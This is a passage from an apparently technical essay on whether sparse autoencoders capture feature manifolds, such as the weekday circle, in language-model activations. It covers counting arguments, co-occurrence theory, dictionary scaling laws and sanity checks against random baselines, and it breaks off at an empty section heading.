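Bhalla and colleagues also report a result that favours sparse autoencoders. They used labels to choose the three most relevant latents for weekdays and for colours. The latents' own strengths showed the shape poorly, but projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three decoder directions showed it much better. So the dictionary may contain a few directions that are good for viewing the ring, even though the encoder doesn't use them as coordinates. A comparison with random directions would make the evidence stronger, because almost any three directions would show a squashed ring if the sentences differed mainly in the day.

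The evidence so far supports the point each side emphasises. The SAEs kept enough of these manifolds for people to rebuild them, but anyone who reads the latents one at a time will miss most of the structure. We can't tell from the latents whether the divisions between them exist in the model. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs cut a continuous circle into arcs, so separate latents for Monday and Tuesday would appear whether Llama represents weekdays as seven separate states or as a smooth ring.

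## Could there be more manifolds than concepts?

How much someone misses by reading latents one at a time depends on how many shapes there are to miss. One line of reasoning suggests that there could be a huge number:

1. A feature manifold is a relation among concepts. The weekday circle is the order of the seven days, not an eighth day.
2. A single concept can take part in many relations. The number 8 has a place among the whole numbers, among the even numbers and, as August, in the year.
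3. There may therefore be more manifolds than concepts.
4. A dictionary with one entry per concept has no entries for relations, so it may miss most of the structure in a model's activations.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Mendel's post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, comes closest. It makes a version of steps 1 and 4 but doesn't compare the number of shapes with the number of concepts.

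### What a list of features leaves out

Mendel judges an explanation of a model's activations by whether someone could use it to build a working replacement for them. Suppose an SAE has produced a flawless list of 100 million features, each with a clear description, and you know which ones are active on any input. On Mendel's reading of the superposition hypothesis, the features' specific directions hardly matter as long as they are nearly orthogonal, so you could draw new ones at random.

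Mendel argues that this replacement would contain less information than the original and that a model could do less with it. The feature for Monday would still be active on Mondays, but the seven days would no longer lie in calendar order. Sending the SAE's decoder directions with the list would restore the order, but Mendel rules that out because a table of millions of vectors explains no more than the model's own weights do.

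The post also cites maps of decoder directions drawn with UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. If the descriptions covered everything important, the maps should look random, but related latents form intricate clusters. Feature splitting is similar evidence, because the latents it produces have related meanings and directions. Both are weaker evidence than the circle, because a cluster shows only that some concepts resemble one another, which a list could convey with topic headings.

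Mendel argues from one circle to many by appealing to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the light is good. The weekday circle was unusually easy to recognise, and researchers may have missed shapes that are harder to see. Mendel thinks it more natural to assume that such structure is "ubiquitous" than to believe in superposition "plus an occasional circle". This is a good reason to distrust a low count of manifolds, but it doesn't tell us how many more there are.

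One objection under the post was that Mendel concedes too much by allowing that an explanation might include the correlations between features. The dot products of every pair of vectors determine the whole arrangement except for its rotation, so they already determine the circle. That is true of dot products, but it applies to correlations, meaning how often features occur together, only if the model turns correlations into dot products. Research on language statistics suggests that models do something close to this.

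Another reader doubted that the streetlight effect explains why people keep finding circles. If moving forward one day is the same linear operation from every starting day, and seven moves bring you back, then that operation can only rotate planes and leave everything else fixed. Circles would then be common whether or not anyone was looking for them.

Mendel also gives a reason to be careful about step 3. The text a model learns from contains far more structure than the model uses, so an interpretability method may reveal structure that the model ignores. In the post's example, a space arranges sentences by meaning, so a sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. Both clusters exist, but they follow from the arrangement by meaning, and no part of the model needs to use either one.

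### Do the numbers add up?

Suppose a model has $N$ concepts, each concept takes part in $r$ manifolds on average, and each manifold contains $s$ concepts on average. Counting all the memberships from both sides gives $Nr = Ms$, so the number of manifolds is

$$M = \frac{Nr}{s}$$

Manifolds outnumber concepts only if the average number of manifolds each concept belongs to, $r$, is greater than the average number of concepts on each manifold, $s$. The seven days of the week share one ring, so in that example $s$ is 7 and $r$ is 1. If every manifold containing the days held seven concepts, each day would have to belong to more than seven manifolds for manifolds to outnumber concepts.

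Numbers are a more promising case. In Llama 3.1 8B, each number has a place in about seven shapes, counting the six number circles of Feucht and colleagues and the steadily growing component of the helix. But each shape covers a hundred numbers or more, so there are still far fewer shapes than numbers.

A model can also have several number lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reports separate curves for the number of characters in a token, the number so far in the current line, the maximum line width and the number of characters left. The value 40 could appear on at least three of them. You could call this one concept with three shapes, or you could count "40 characters so far" and "40 characters left" as different concepts, in which case the number of concepts grows with the number of shapes.

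Some relations also serve many concepts at once, as the word-vector direction from "man" to "woman" does for "king" and "queen".

Geometry also limits the number of shapes, at least if each concept has one fixed vector. Once you subtract their average, the vectors for the seven days of the week span at most six dimensions, enough for three planes at right angles to one another. The days can therefore form at most three rings in fully separate planes, and $N$ concepts can form at most $N/2$. There can be more shapes than concepts only if the shapes share dimensions or the activations vary in ways that one vector per concept can't describe.

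However, shapes that share dimensions need almost no extra dimensions. Suppose the seven day vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel. For each arrangement, there is a plane onto which the days can be projected to form a perfect ring of radius 0.53. A probe with the right labels could find the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday just as easily as the calendar order.

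In that sense seven concepts have 360 circles, and step 3 is true but uninteresting. None of the 360 planes stands out in the activations, because the vectors vary equally in every direction of their six-dimensional space. In real models the calendar order does stand out, so something must make some pairs of days more similar than others.

### How regular text makes a circle

Karkada and colleagues find that source of similarity in how often words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together. Their measure of association is

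$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

The co-occurrence score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that. Simple word-vector models learn the strongest patterns in the table of scores for all word pairs. With enough dimensions, and under some technical conditions, the dot product of two word vectors equals the score for those two words.

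If the association between two days depends only on the gap between them, each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, are always waves.

An invented example with seven days shows how this makes a circle. Let the similarity be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Now give each day the value of a cosine wave that completes one cycle per week: 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Multiplying Monday's row of the table by these values gives

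$$1(1) + 0.6(0.62 + 0.62) + 0.3(-0.22 - 0.22) + 0.1(-0.90 - 0.90) = 1.43$$

Tuesday's row gives 0.89, which is 1.43 times Tuesday's value of 0.62. The same happens for every day, so the wave keeps its shape and grows by a factor of 1.43, its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same length has the same eigenvalue. For waves with $k$ cycles per week, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\left(0.6\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + 0.3\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7} + 0.1\cos\frac{6\pi k}{7}\right)$$

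| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Order of days around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | removed by PCA | none, since all days have the same value |
| 1 | 1.43, twice | 72% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.32, twice | 16% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.25, twice | 12% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

PCA subtracts the average of the seven days, which removes the constant pattern with eigenvalue 3. The two waves with eigenvalue 1.43 then become the first two principal components. One gives each day's cosine coordinate and the other its sine coordinate, so plotting one against the other places the days around a circle in calendar order.

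The circle depends on similarity falling with distance. If every pair of days had a similarity of 0.33, the same average as before, the constant pattern would still have an eigenvalue of 3, but the other six eigenvalues would all be 0.67 and PCA would not single out the calendar order. So Mendel is right that the order matters and not just the resemblance, though pairwise statistics can contain that order, as the commenter says.

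Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months, or two historical years, falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Unlike months, years don't wrap around, so their waves don't fit a whole number of times into the range, and the predicted shape is an open, rippled curve. They also assumed that the association between two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. The strongest patterns should then change slowly across the map, and they found similar patterns in word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model.

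This theory is a good reason to expect many manifolds. Time and place are common subjects, and words for age, temperature or price could plausibly have similar statistics. Karkada and colleagues write of a "zoo" of such manifolds, but they prove their results only for word-vector models. In larger models, the theory matches observations but has not been proved.

The same research suggests that each manifold is large. When the researchers deleted all associations between different months from a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a ring in the right order. (They left out May because of its other meaning.) The order survived because words such as "ski" and "beach" are associated with some months more than others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

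A large part of the vocabulary thus belongs to the circle of months, not only twelve words. In the formula for $M$, regular co-occurrence raises the number of shapes that a concept belongs to, but also the number of concepts in each shape.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest another reason for a model to bend its representations, which has to do with what later layers can read. If a model represents temperature $z$ along a straight line, a dot product can give only a multiple of $z$. If the line bends so that another direction represents $z^2$, a dot product plus a constant can give

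$$40z - z^2 - 400 = -(z - 20)^2$$

This score is highest at exactly 20 degrees. Curvature lets a single linear step pick out a value in the middle of a range, so it could be useful even where co-occurrence doesn't produce it. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model learned the curve for that purpose.

### A ring made of ordinary features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced a circle of months in a setting where they knew every feature. They represented each passage of Wikipedia text as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appear in it. They then trained an autoencoder to compress this list into, for example, 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. Each word was one feature by construction, and the season had no feature of its own. The vectors for the twelve months still formed a ring, with "Christmas"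 and "summer" next to the months they usually occur with.

The ring arises because interference between features, which the standard account of superposition treats as noise, can be helpful. For example, if the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the score for "Christmas", which is often correct. If all twelve months appear in a passage, as in a table of dates, their contributions to that score nearly cancel.

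The effect can be strong, as it was for words about the Beatles. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it explained over half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

In this network, a dictionary with one entry per word would include every feature. The ring is the arrangement of twelve of these entries, so anyone with their vectors could plot it. Step 4 therefore fails here if "miss" means that the dictionary lacks the information. However, you couldn't tell from a plain list of the words that you should plot those twelve together.

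The number of shapes that appear also depends on how many hidden dimensions a network has. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs, and with twelve, each feature got its own dimension and no shape was left. In their autoencoders trained on text, as the hidden size increased, the months lost their ring before the first ten Roman numerals lost their order. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made arrangements based on correlation more likely even with more hidden dimensions.

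If language models behaved the same way, a bigger one could have fewer shapes of this kind. They may well behave differently, because the autoencoder, unlike a language model, ignores word order and only has to reproduce its input.

Some manifolds can't be a by-product of co-occurrence. In modular addition, no two numbers appear together more often than any others, yet the network learns circles because it needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. Prieto and colleagues call features like these circles value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding features, which record whether something, such as a word, is present.

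They give another example of value-coding, a network that learned the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities. A linear probe could place cities it hadn't been trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the embedding that represent the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

The removal test makes the coordinates convincing as a unit of their own, and anyone who wants to count manifolds would have to run such a test on each candidate. The weekday circle seems to belong in both categories, because text statistics can account for its shape and Engels and colleagues changed Mistral's answers by moving activations around it. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two cases in real language models to future work.

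### How many shapes have people found?

The largest search so far doesn't support a huge number of manifolds. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,500 clusters in GPT-2 and Mistral and found five shapes, or 0.2%. Even if only one SAE latent in a hundred stood for a distinct concept, each model would have dozens or hundreds of concepts for every shape found in it.

One of the researchers similarly replied under Mendel's post that interesting geometry hadn't seemed ubiquitous in this search, though the models or SAEs might have been too small.

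There is reason to think that the search missed some manifolds. It covered the 500 GPT-2 clusters whose latents had the highest average cosine similarity, which favours tight bundles of directions over groups of latents that span a shape from very different angles. It found the manifold for years only in GPT-2, although nothing suggests that Mistral has learned less about dates. An SAE can also reveal only the shapes that it has assigned latents to.

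In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues titled a section of their paper "Manifolds are Ubiquitous in LLM Representations". They ran PCA on the activations from their templated sentences, and every concept they show has a recognisable shape. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-like surface with hue around it and lightness as another dimension. Their steering results suggest that at least some of the shapes affect the model's behaviour.

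That is good evidence that shapes are easy to find for concepts of this sort, but it doesn't show how common they are among all concepts, because the researchers chose families they expected to have a shape. A template in which only the temperature changes also removes most other variation, so the curve can show up in the top principal components even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variation in ordinary text.

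The two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues started with groups of latents and checked how many formed manifolds, while Bhalla and colleagues started with ordered concepts and checked whether those formed manifolds. We would expect both results if most families of ordered concepts form manifolds but such families make up a small part of what a model represents.

Bhalla and colleagues also searched without labels, by grouping latents by how they fire together. They report that the search recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and they show one that nobody had described before, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. This new manifold supports Mendel's suspicion that people have mostly found what they were looking for, but one example is far from enough to show that there are more manifolds than concepts.

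A fairer estimate would need a random sample of concepts, such as word families drawn at random from a thesaurus. Researchers could predict from co-occurrence which families should form a shape, then check each prediction with PCA on ordinary text and with an intervention. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, "ubiquitous" is best understood as a claim about concepts with a natural order, and it may well be true of those.

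### What counts as one manifold?

Even a perfect search would need a rule for counting what it found. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set with a distance between its members. A feature can therefore be a single point, such as the Eiffel Tower, or a larger set, such as a tree of categories, a stretch of time or a circle of hues. Their central hypothesis is that a model represents each feature by a set of directions with the same topology, meaning the same connections and holes.

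Under this definition, each weekday can be a one-point feature and the week can be another feature with seven members. That makes eight features for seven concepts, so step 3 is true by definition. Other definitions give different totals for the same activations:

- The irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues is meant to exclude single directions and would count one weekday circle.
- Counting each ring in the eigenvalue table separately would give three, even though all three come from one set of similarities.
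- Bhalla and colleagues treat a ray as the simplest manifold, so every ordinary one-dimensional feature adds one to the total.
- Someone who insists on a continuous curve, and accepts the evidence of Gupta and colleagues that the days are separate states, would count none.

The calendar raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Modell and colleagues show that the 365 dates of the year lie around a loop in OpenAI's text embeddings. The months also form a ring, and the seasonal words that Karkada and colleagues studied follow the same cycle. These could be three manifolds, or one annual loop that appears in three sets of words. To decide, you would have to test whether moving an activation along one loop also changes what the model does with the others.

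Flat pictures make the count less certain still. Modell and colleagues replotted Mistral's weekday and month rings in three dimensions and found that they weave up and down through the third. They argue that distance along such a bent shape, and not the shape's outline in a plane, is what corresponds to distance between concepts. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2c$. If $c$ is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the concepts, then for nearby concepts

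$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Every short step is therefore stretched by the same factor, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$, and so is any path made up of short steps. The order of points along GPT-2's curve of years matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99.

This would be a useful rule for rejecting accidental shapes, but it has limits. The smoothness condition doesn't hold for the exponential decline that Karkada and colleagues use, because it has a sharp peak at zero distance. Taken literally, that decline gives an infinitely long curve with ever finer ripples, although a hundred years are too few points for this to matter. The rule also requires someone to say in advance how far apart the concepts are. People can do that for dates and colours, but not for a manifold that relates concepts in a way nobody has thought of.

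## Would a larger dictionary find the missing manifolds?

A manifold missing from an SAE with a million latents might turn up in one with a hundred million. Templeton and colleagues found that the more often a concept came up in the training data, the more likely their SAEs were to have a latent for it, and that larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

Enlarging the dictionary works if the extra latents lower the error most by representing new features. When every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each and a second adds nothing. A manifold can often use another latent, because dividing a circle more finely, for example, keeps lowering the error. Bhalla and colleagues call this division tiling, and shattering and dilution are its two forms. A larger SAE might use its new latents to tile the manifolds it already represents.

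### Which features get the latents?

Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen, using a model that they adapted from research on neural scaling laws. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that the features lie in subspaces at right angles to one another. The SAE's total loss then splits into one term per feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

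Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, $L(n)$ is the average loss on a feature that has $n$ latents, and $N$ is the size of the SAE. Number the features from the most common to the rarest. The model assumes two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means features quickly become rare as you go down the list. A small $\beta$ means the loss on a manifold falls slowly as it gets more latents, so adding another can still reduce the loss when it already has many.

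At the best allocation, an extra latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, or the SAE could gain by moving one. For feature $i$ that amount is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting it equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features converges to a finite number $Z$. The most common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents, $1/Z$, however large the SAE gets. The list of features found ends at the feature $D$ that gets about one latent:

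$$\frac{N}{Z}\,D^{-\gamma} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.75, so a million latents reach about 32,000 features if we ignore the constant and about 12,000 if we include it. The most common feature uses about 290,000 latents, and the tenth uses 13,000. Making the SAE ten times larger multiplies the number of features by only 5.6. The exponent is more reliable than either feature count, because the constant also depends on how much a feature's first latent helps.

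If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a dictionary with a million latents finds about 260,000 features.

The total loss falls as a smooth power law in both cases, $N^{-\beta}$ in the first and $N^{-\alpha}$ in the second. So you can't tell from a steadily falling loss whether a larger SAE is finding new features or tiling old ones.

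### How many directions does a manifold need?

The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape. On a circle with one active latent, the squared error falls as $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ is 2 and extra latents soon reduce the error very little. Shapes with more dimensions are harder to cover, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of directions these shapes need in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

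Suppose a feature lies in a subspace of $d$ dimensions at distance $t$ from the origin, and the SAE may use at most $k$ latents at a time to represent it, where $k$ is less than $d$. To bring every point within an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat slice of the subspace, and the points on the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that slice form a band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions has at most $kN^k$ such slices, and their bands must together cover the feature. Solving for $N$ gives the bound on dictionary size.

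For a fixed $k$ and a small enough error, the number of latents grows exponentially with the dimension. The table shows this for one active latent and an error of 10%, leaving out the constant $C$. The last column gives $2/(d-1)$, the largest $\beta$ that the bound allows for the squared error.

| Dimension of subspace | Directions needed | Largest possible β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 |
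| 5 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10 million | 0.29 |

These are growth rates, not predictions, because $C$ depends on $d$, on $k$ and on how much of the sphere the feature fills. The numbers also fall quickly as more latents are active. In eight dimensions, two active latents reduce the 10 million to 1,000, and four reduce it to 10. With eight or more, the bound disappears because a basis of eight directions can represent every point exactly.

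The theorem also idealises the problem by considering a single feature without noise. It concerns the worst error at any point, whereas training minimises the average error. It assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in all its dimensions, which a curve winding through eight dimensions doesn't do. The number of directions needed to cover such a curve grows only in proportion to $t/\varepsilon$. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to noisy sums of features, but only when the total number of active latents is below $d$. Real SAEs often have 50 or more, so the extension often doesn't apply to a feature with eight dimensions.

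The original bound could still matter in practice, because many features share those 50 latents and each may get only one or two. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial data with TopK SAEs. With 64 active latents, about 32 latents accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, the number rose to about 647. A four-dimensional feature needed about eight latents in both cases.

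### Are real SAEs in the bad regime?

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that they are. To estimate $\alpha$, they plotted how often each latent fires against its rank for SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent stands for one feature. By their definition, however, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ about −0.3 to −0.4. A negative $\alpha$ is below any possible $\beta$, so on this reading the SAEs would be in the good regime.

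The estimate is weak either way, because tiling itself would change how often each latent fires. Michaud and colleagues also try an alternative they call highly speculative, borrowing $\alpha$ from the scaling laws of language models, which gives values between 0.07 and 0.34. Even at 0.34, the bound on $\beta$ implies that a manifold would have to fill at least seven dimensions to push an SAE into the bad regime, and at 0.07 it would have to fill about 30. Circles of weekdays, curves of years and bowls of colours have far too few dimensions to do this.

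Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ using SAEs trained on single artificial shapes. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. That probably understates $\beta$, because the allocation of latents depends only on the part of the loss that extra latents can still remove, while the measured loss also includes a sparsity penalty that can't fall to zero. They think the best argument against SAEs being in the bad regime is probably that their toy SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents when the points varied in distance from the centre. JumpReLU SAEs levelled off in the same way.

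They also looked for tiling directly. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many decoder directions would have a very close neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, neighbours were closer than expected by chance, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined, these neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't sharing a manifold.

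This is stronger evidence against dense tiling of circles than against tiling of larger shapes. When a thousand directions are scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, each direction's nearest neighbour is typically at a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and evenly spaced directions would be further apart. The manifolds that could absorb the most latents would therefore be the hardest to detect this way.

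### Does curvature limit what width can buy?

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and fitted a power law to how the error falls as the dictionary gets wider. OpenAI researchers had earlier found an exponent of 0.181 at one layer of GPT-4, and the exponents for the Gemma models were within about 0.03 of this at the same relative depth. With an exponent of 0.181, using ten times as many latents removes only about a third of the error.

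The exponent varied a lot between layers. Zaher and colleagues estimated the local dimension and curvature of the activations at each layer. Widening the dictionary helped least where the activations were most curved. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers. Because curvature changes with depth, the researchers also predicted the exponent for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit. Dimension and curvature together predicted it better than any formula based only on depth.

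To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, as the covering argument suggests. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest SAE. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

Zaher and colleagues interpret the remaining error as a "geometric wall", although they don't claim that it would persist with unlimited latents. They had SAEs of only two widths for most layers, and the wider ones had different training budgets. Curvature alone doesn't cause error, since two or three latents can reconstruct a circle exactly. The error arises only when a shape bends through more dimensions than the active latents can span.

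The study also measures the shape of all of a layer's activations together, not the shape of the manifold for one family of concepts. It is good evidence that extra width helps less where the geometry is more complicated. But an exponent of 0.18 fits both regimes of the capacity model, so it doesn't show whether latents are going to common manifolds instead of rare ones.

### Would better scores show that an SAE had found more?

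An SAE can miss rare features even when there are no manifolds to absorb its latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 present at a time. They then trained SAEs with the same number of latents as directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

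The test is hard because 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions. Still, it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

No one has a list of the true features in a real model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could get good scores without learning much. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

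- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder may move each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder vectors, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent detects a concept such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about Paris, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

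| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 for the best restricted SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. To compute these scores, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.

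Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. Their main comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each score, and no single restricted SAE does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

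The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a target, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The objection therefore weakens their result but doesn't refute it.

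In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a latent represents something the model has learned.

No direct rebuttal of the random-baseline study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a reply, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), largely supports the study's complaint about metrics. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and found that two of its scores shouldn't be used. A version of probing was the most reliable, but even that could not easily distinguish variants of the same design.

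Other studies disagree about how much training adds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary from a model's weights without any training. With 50 latents per probe, this dictionary matched trained SAEs at three of four places in Gemma 3 4B. But in *SAE-Audit* (2026), trained latents detected 58 attributes that medical experts had labelled in clinical trials, while a random dictionary of the same size detected 19. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores based on human labels were clearly lower for an untrained SAE on a vision model, but scores based on common substitutes for those labels barely changed.

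These results can be reconciled. The random dictionary in *SAE-Audit* was not trained at all, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained at least half of the parts of each restricted SAE. The experts' attributes may also be more specific than broad categories such as a text's language, which many directions will partly capture by chance.

A further objection for manifolds is that an SAE could represent a feature through a group of latents even if no single latent means much. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the best five latents together. The trained SAEs outperformed the best restricted ones by 3 to 8%, which they take as evidence against the idea.

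But a probe that detects whether a text is in French doesn't test whether a group of latents preserves the order of the days. Directions drawn uniformly at random in thousands of dimensions would almost never be close enough for Engels and colleagues' clustering to link them. Their method would therefore find no weekday cluster in an SAE whose decoder was frozen at such directions, however well that SAE scored on probing. The weekday cluster in the trained SAE is thus evidence of learning that the usual scores can miss.

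A direct test would be to train ordinary and frozen SAEs of several widths and measure how well a small group of latents recovers each point's position on manifolds that researchers already know. If larger ordinary SAEs recovered rarer manifolds and the frozen ones didn't, that would be much stronger evidence for using more latents than any improvement in the current scores. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

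## Can manifolds be recovered from a trained sparse autoencoder?

Grouping an SAE's latents has already recovered the weekday circle, which is the best reason to keep using SAEs to find manifolds. Even critics such as Bhalla and colleagues accept that an accurate SAE preserves the geometry. On this view, the dictionary already contains the necessary latents, so the remaining task is to work out which ones belong together, and this doesn't require a larger or new kind of dictionary.

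A manifold can be split across many latents. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of the months made up only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on those names. Some of the others may represent something else about the words.

### Scoring pairs of latents

Most grouping methods start by scoring how closely each pair of latents is related. Cosine similarity compares only their decoder directions, while the other common scores compare only when the latents fire.

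Suppose that in a million tokens of text, latent A fires on all 700 names of weekdays and latent B fires only on the 100 Mondays. Several scores could describe this pair:

- Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. Here it is 100/700, or 0.14.
- Conditional co-activation is the share of one latent's firings on which the other also fires. It is 1 if we start from B and 0.14 if we start from A.
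- Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often the two fire together than chance predicts, which is about 1,400 times as often in this case.
- Pearson correlation measures whether the latents' strengths rise and fall together.

Full mutual information also counts the tokens on which only one latent fires or neither does. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) computes this score for every pair of latents, keeps the top 1% of pairs, and runs a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. This gives 814 groups of at least four latents, which the paper uses to organise a study of training data, not to look for shapes.

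Latents can fire together without sharing a manifold. "Monday" and "meeting" often occur in the same emails, and some latents fire on nearly everything. Latents can also share a manifold without firing together, which is a worse problem for a shattered circle. If one latent fires only on Mondays and another only on Thursdays, their Jaccard similarity is zero, as it is for most unrelated pairs. If each fires 100 times in a million tokens, chance predicts only 0.01 joint firings, so you would need several hundred million tokens before finding none was good evidence that the two latents exclude each other.

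### How the Ising model groups latents

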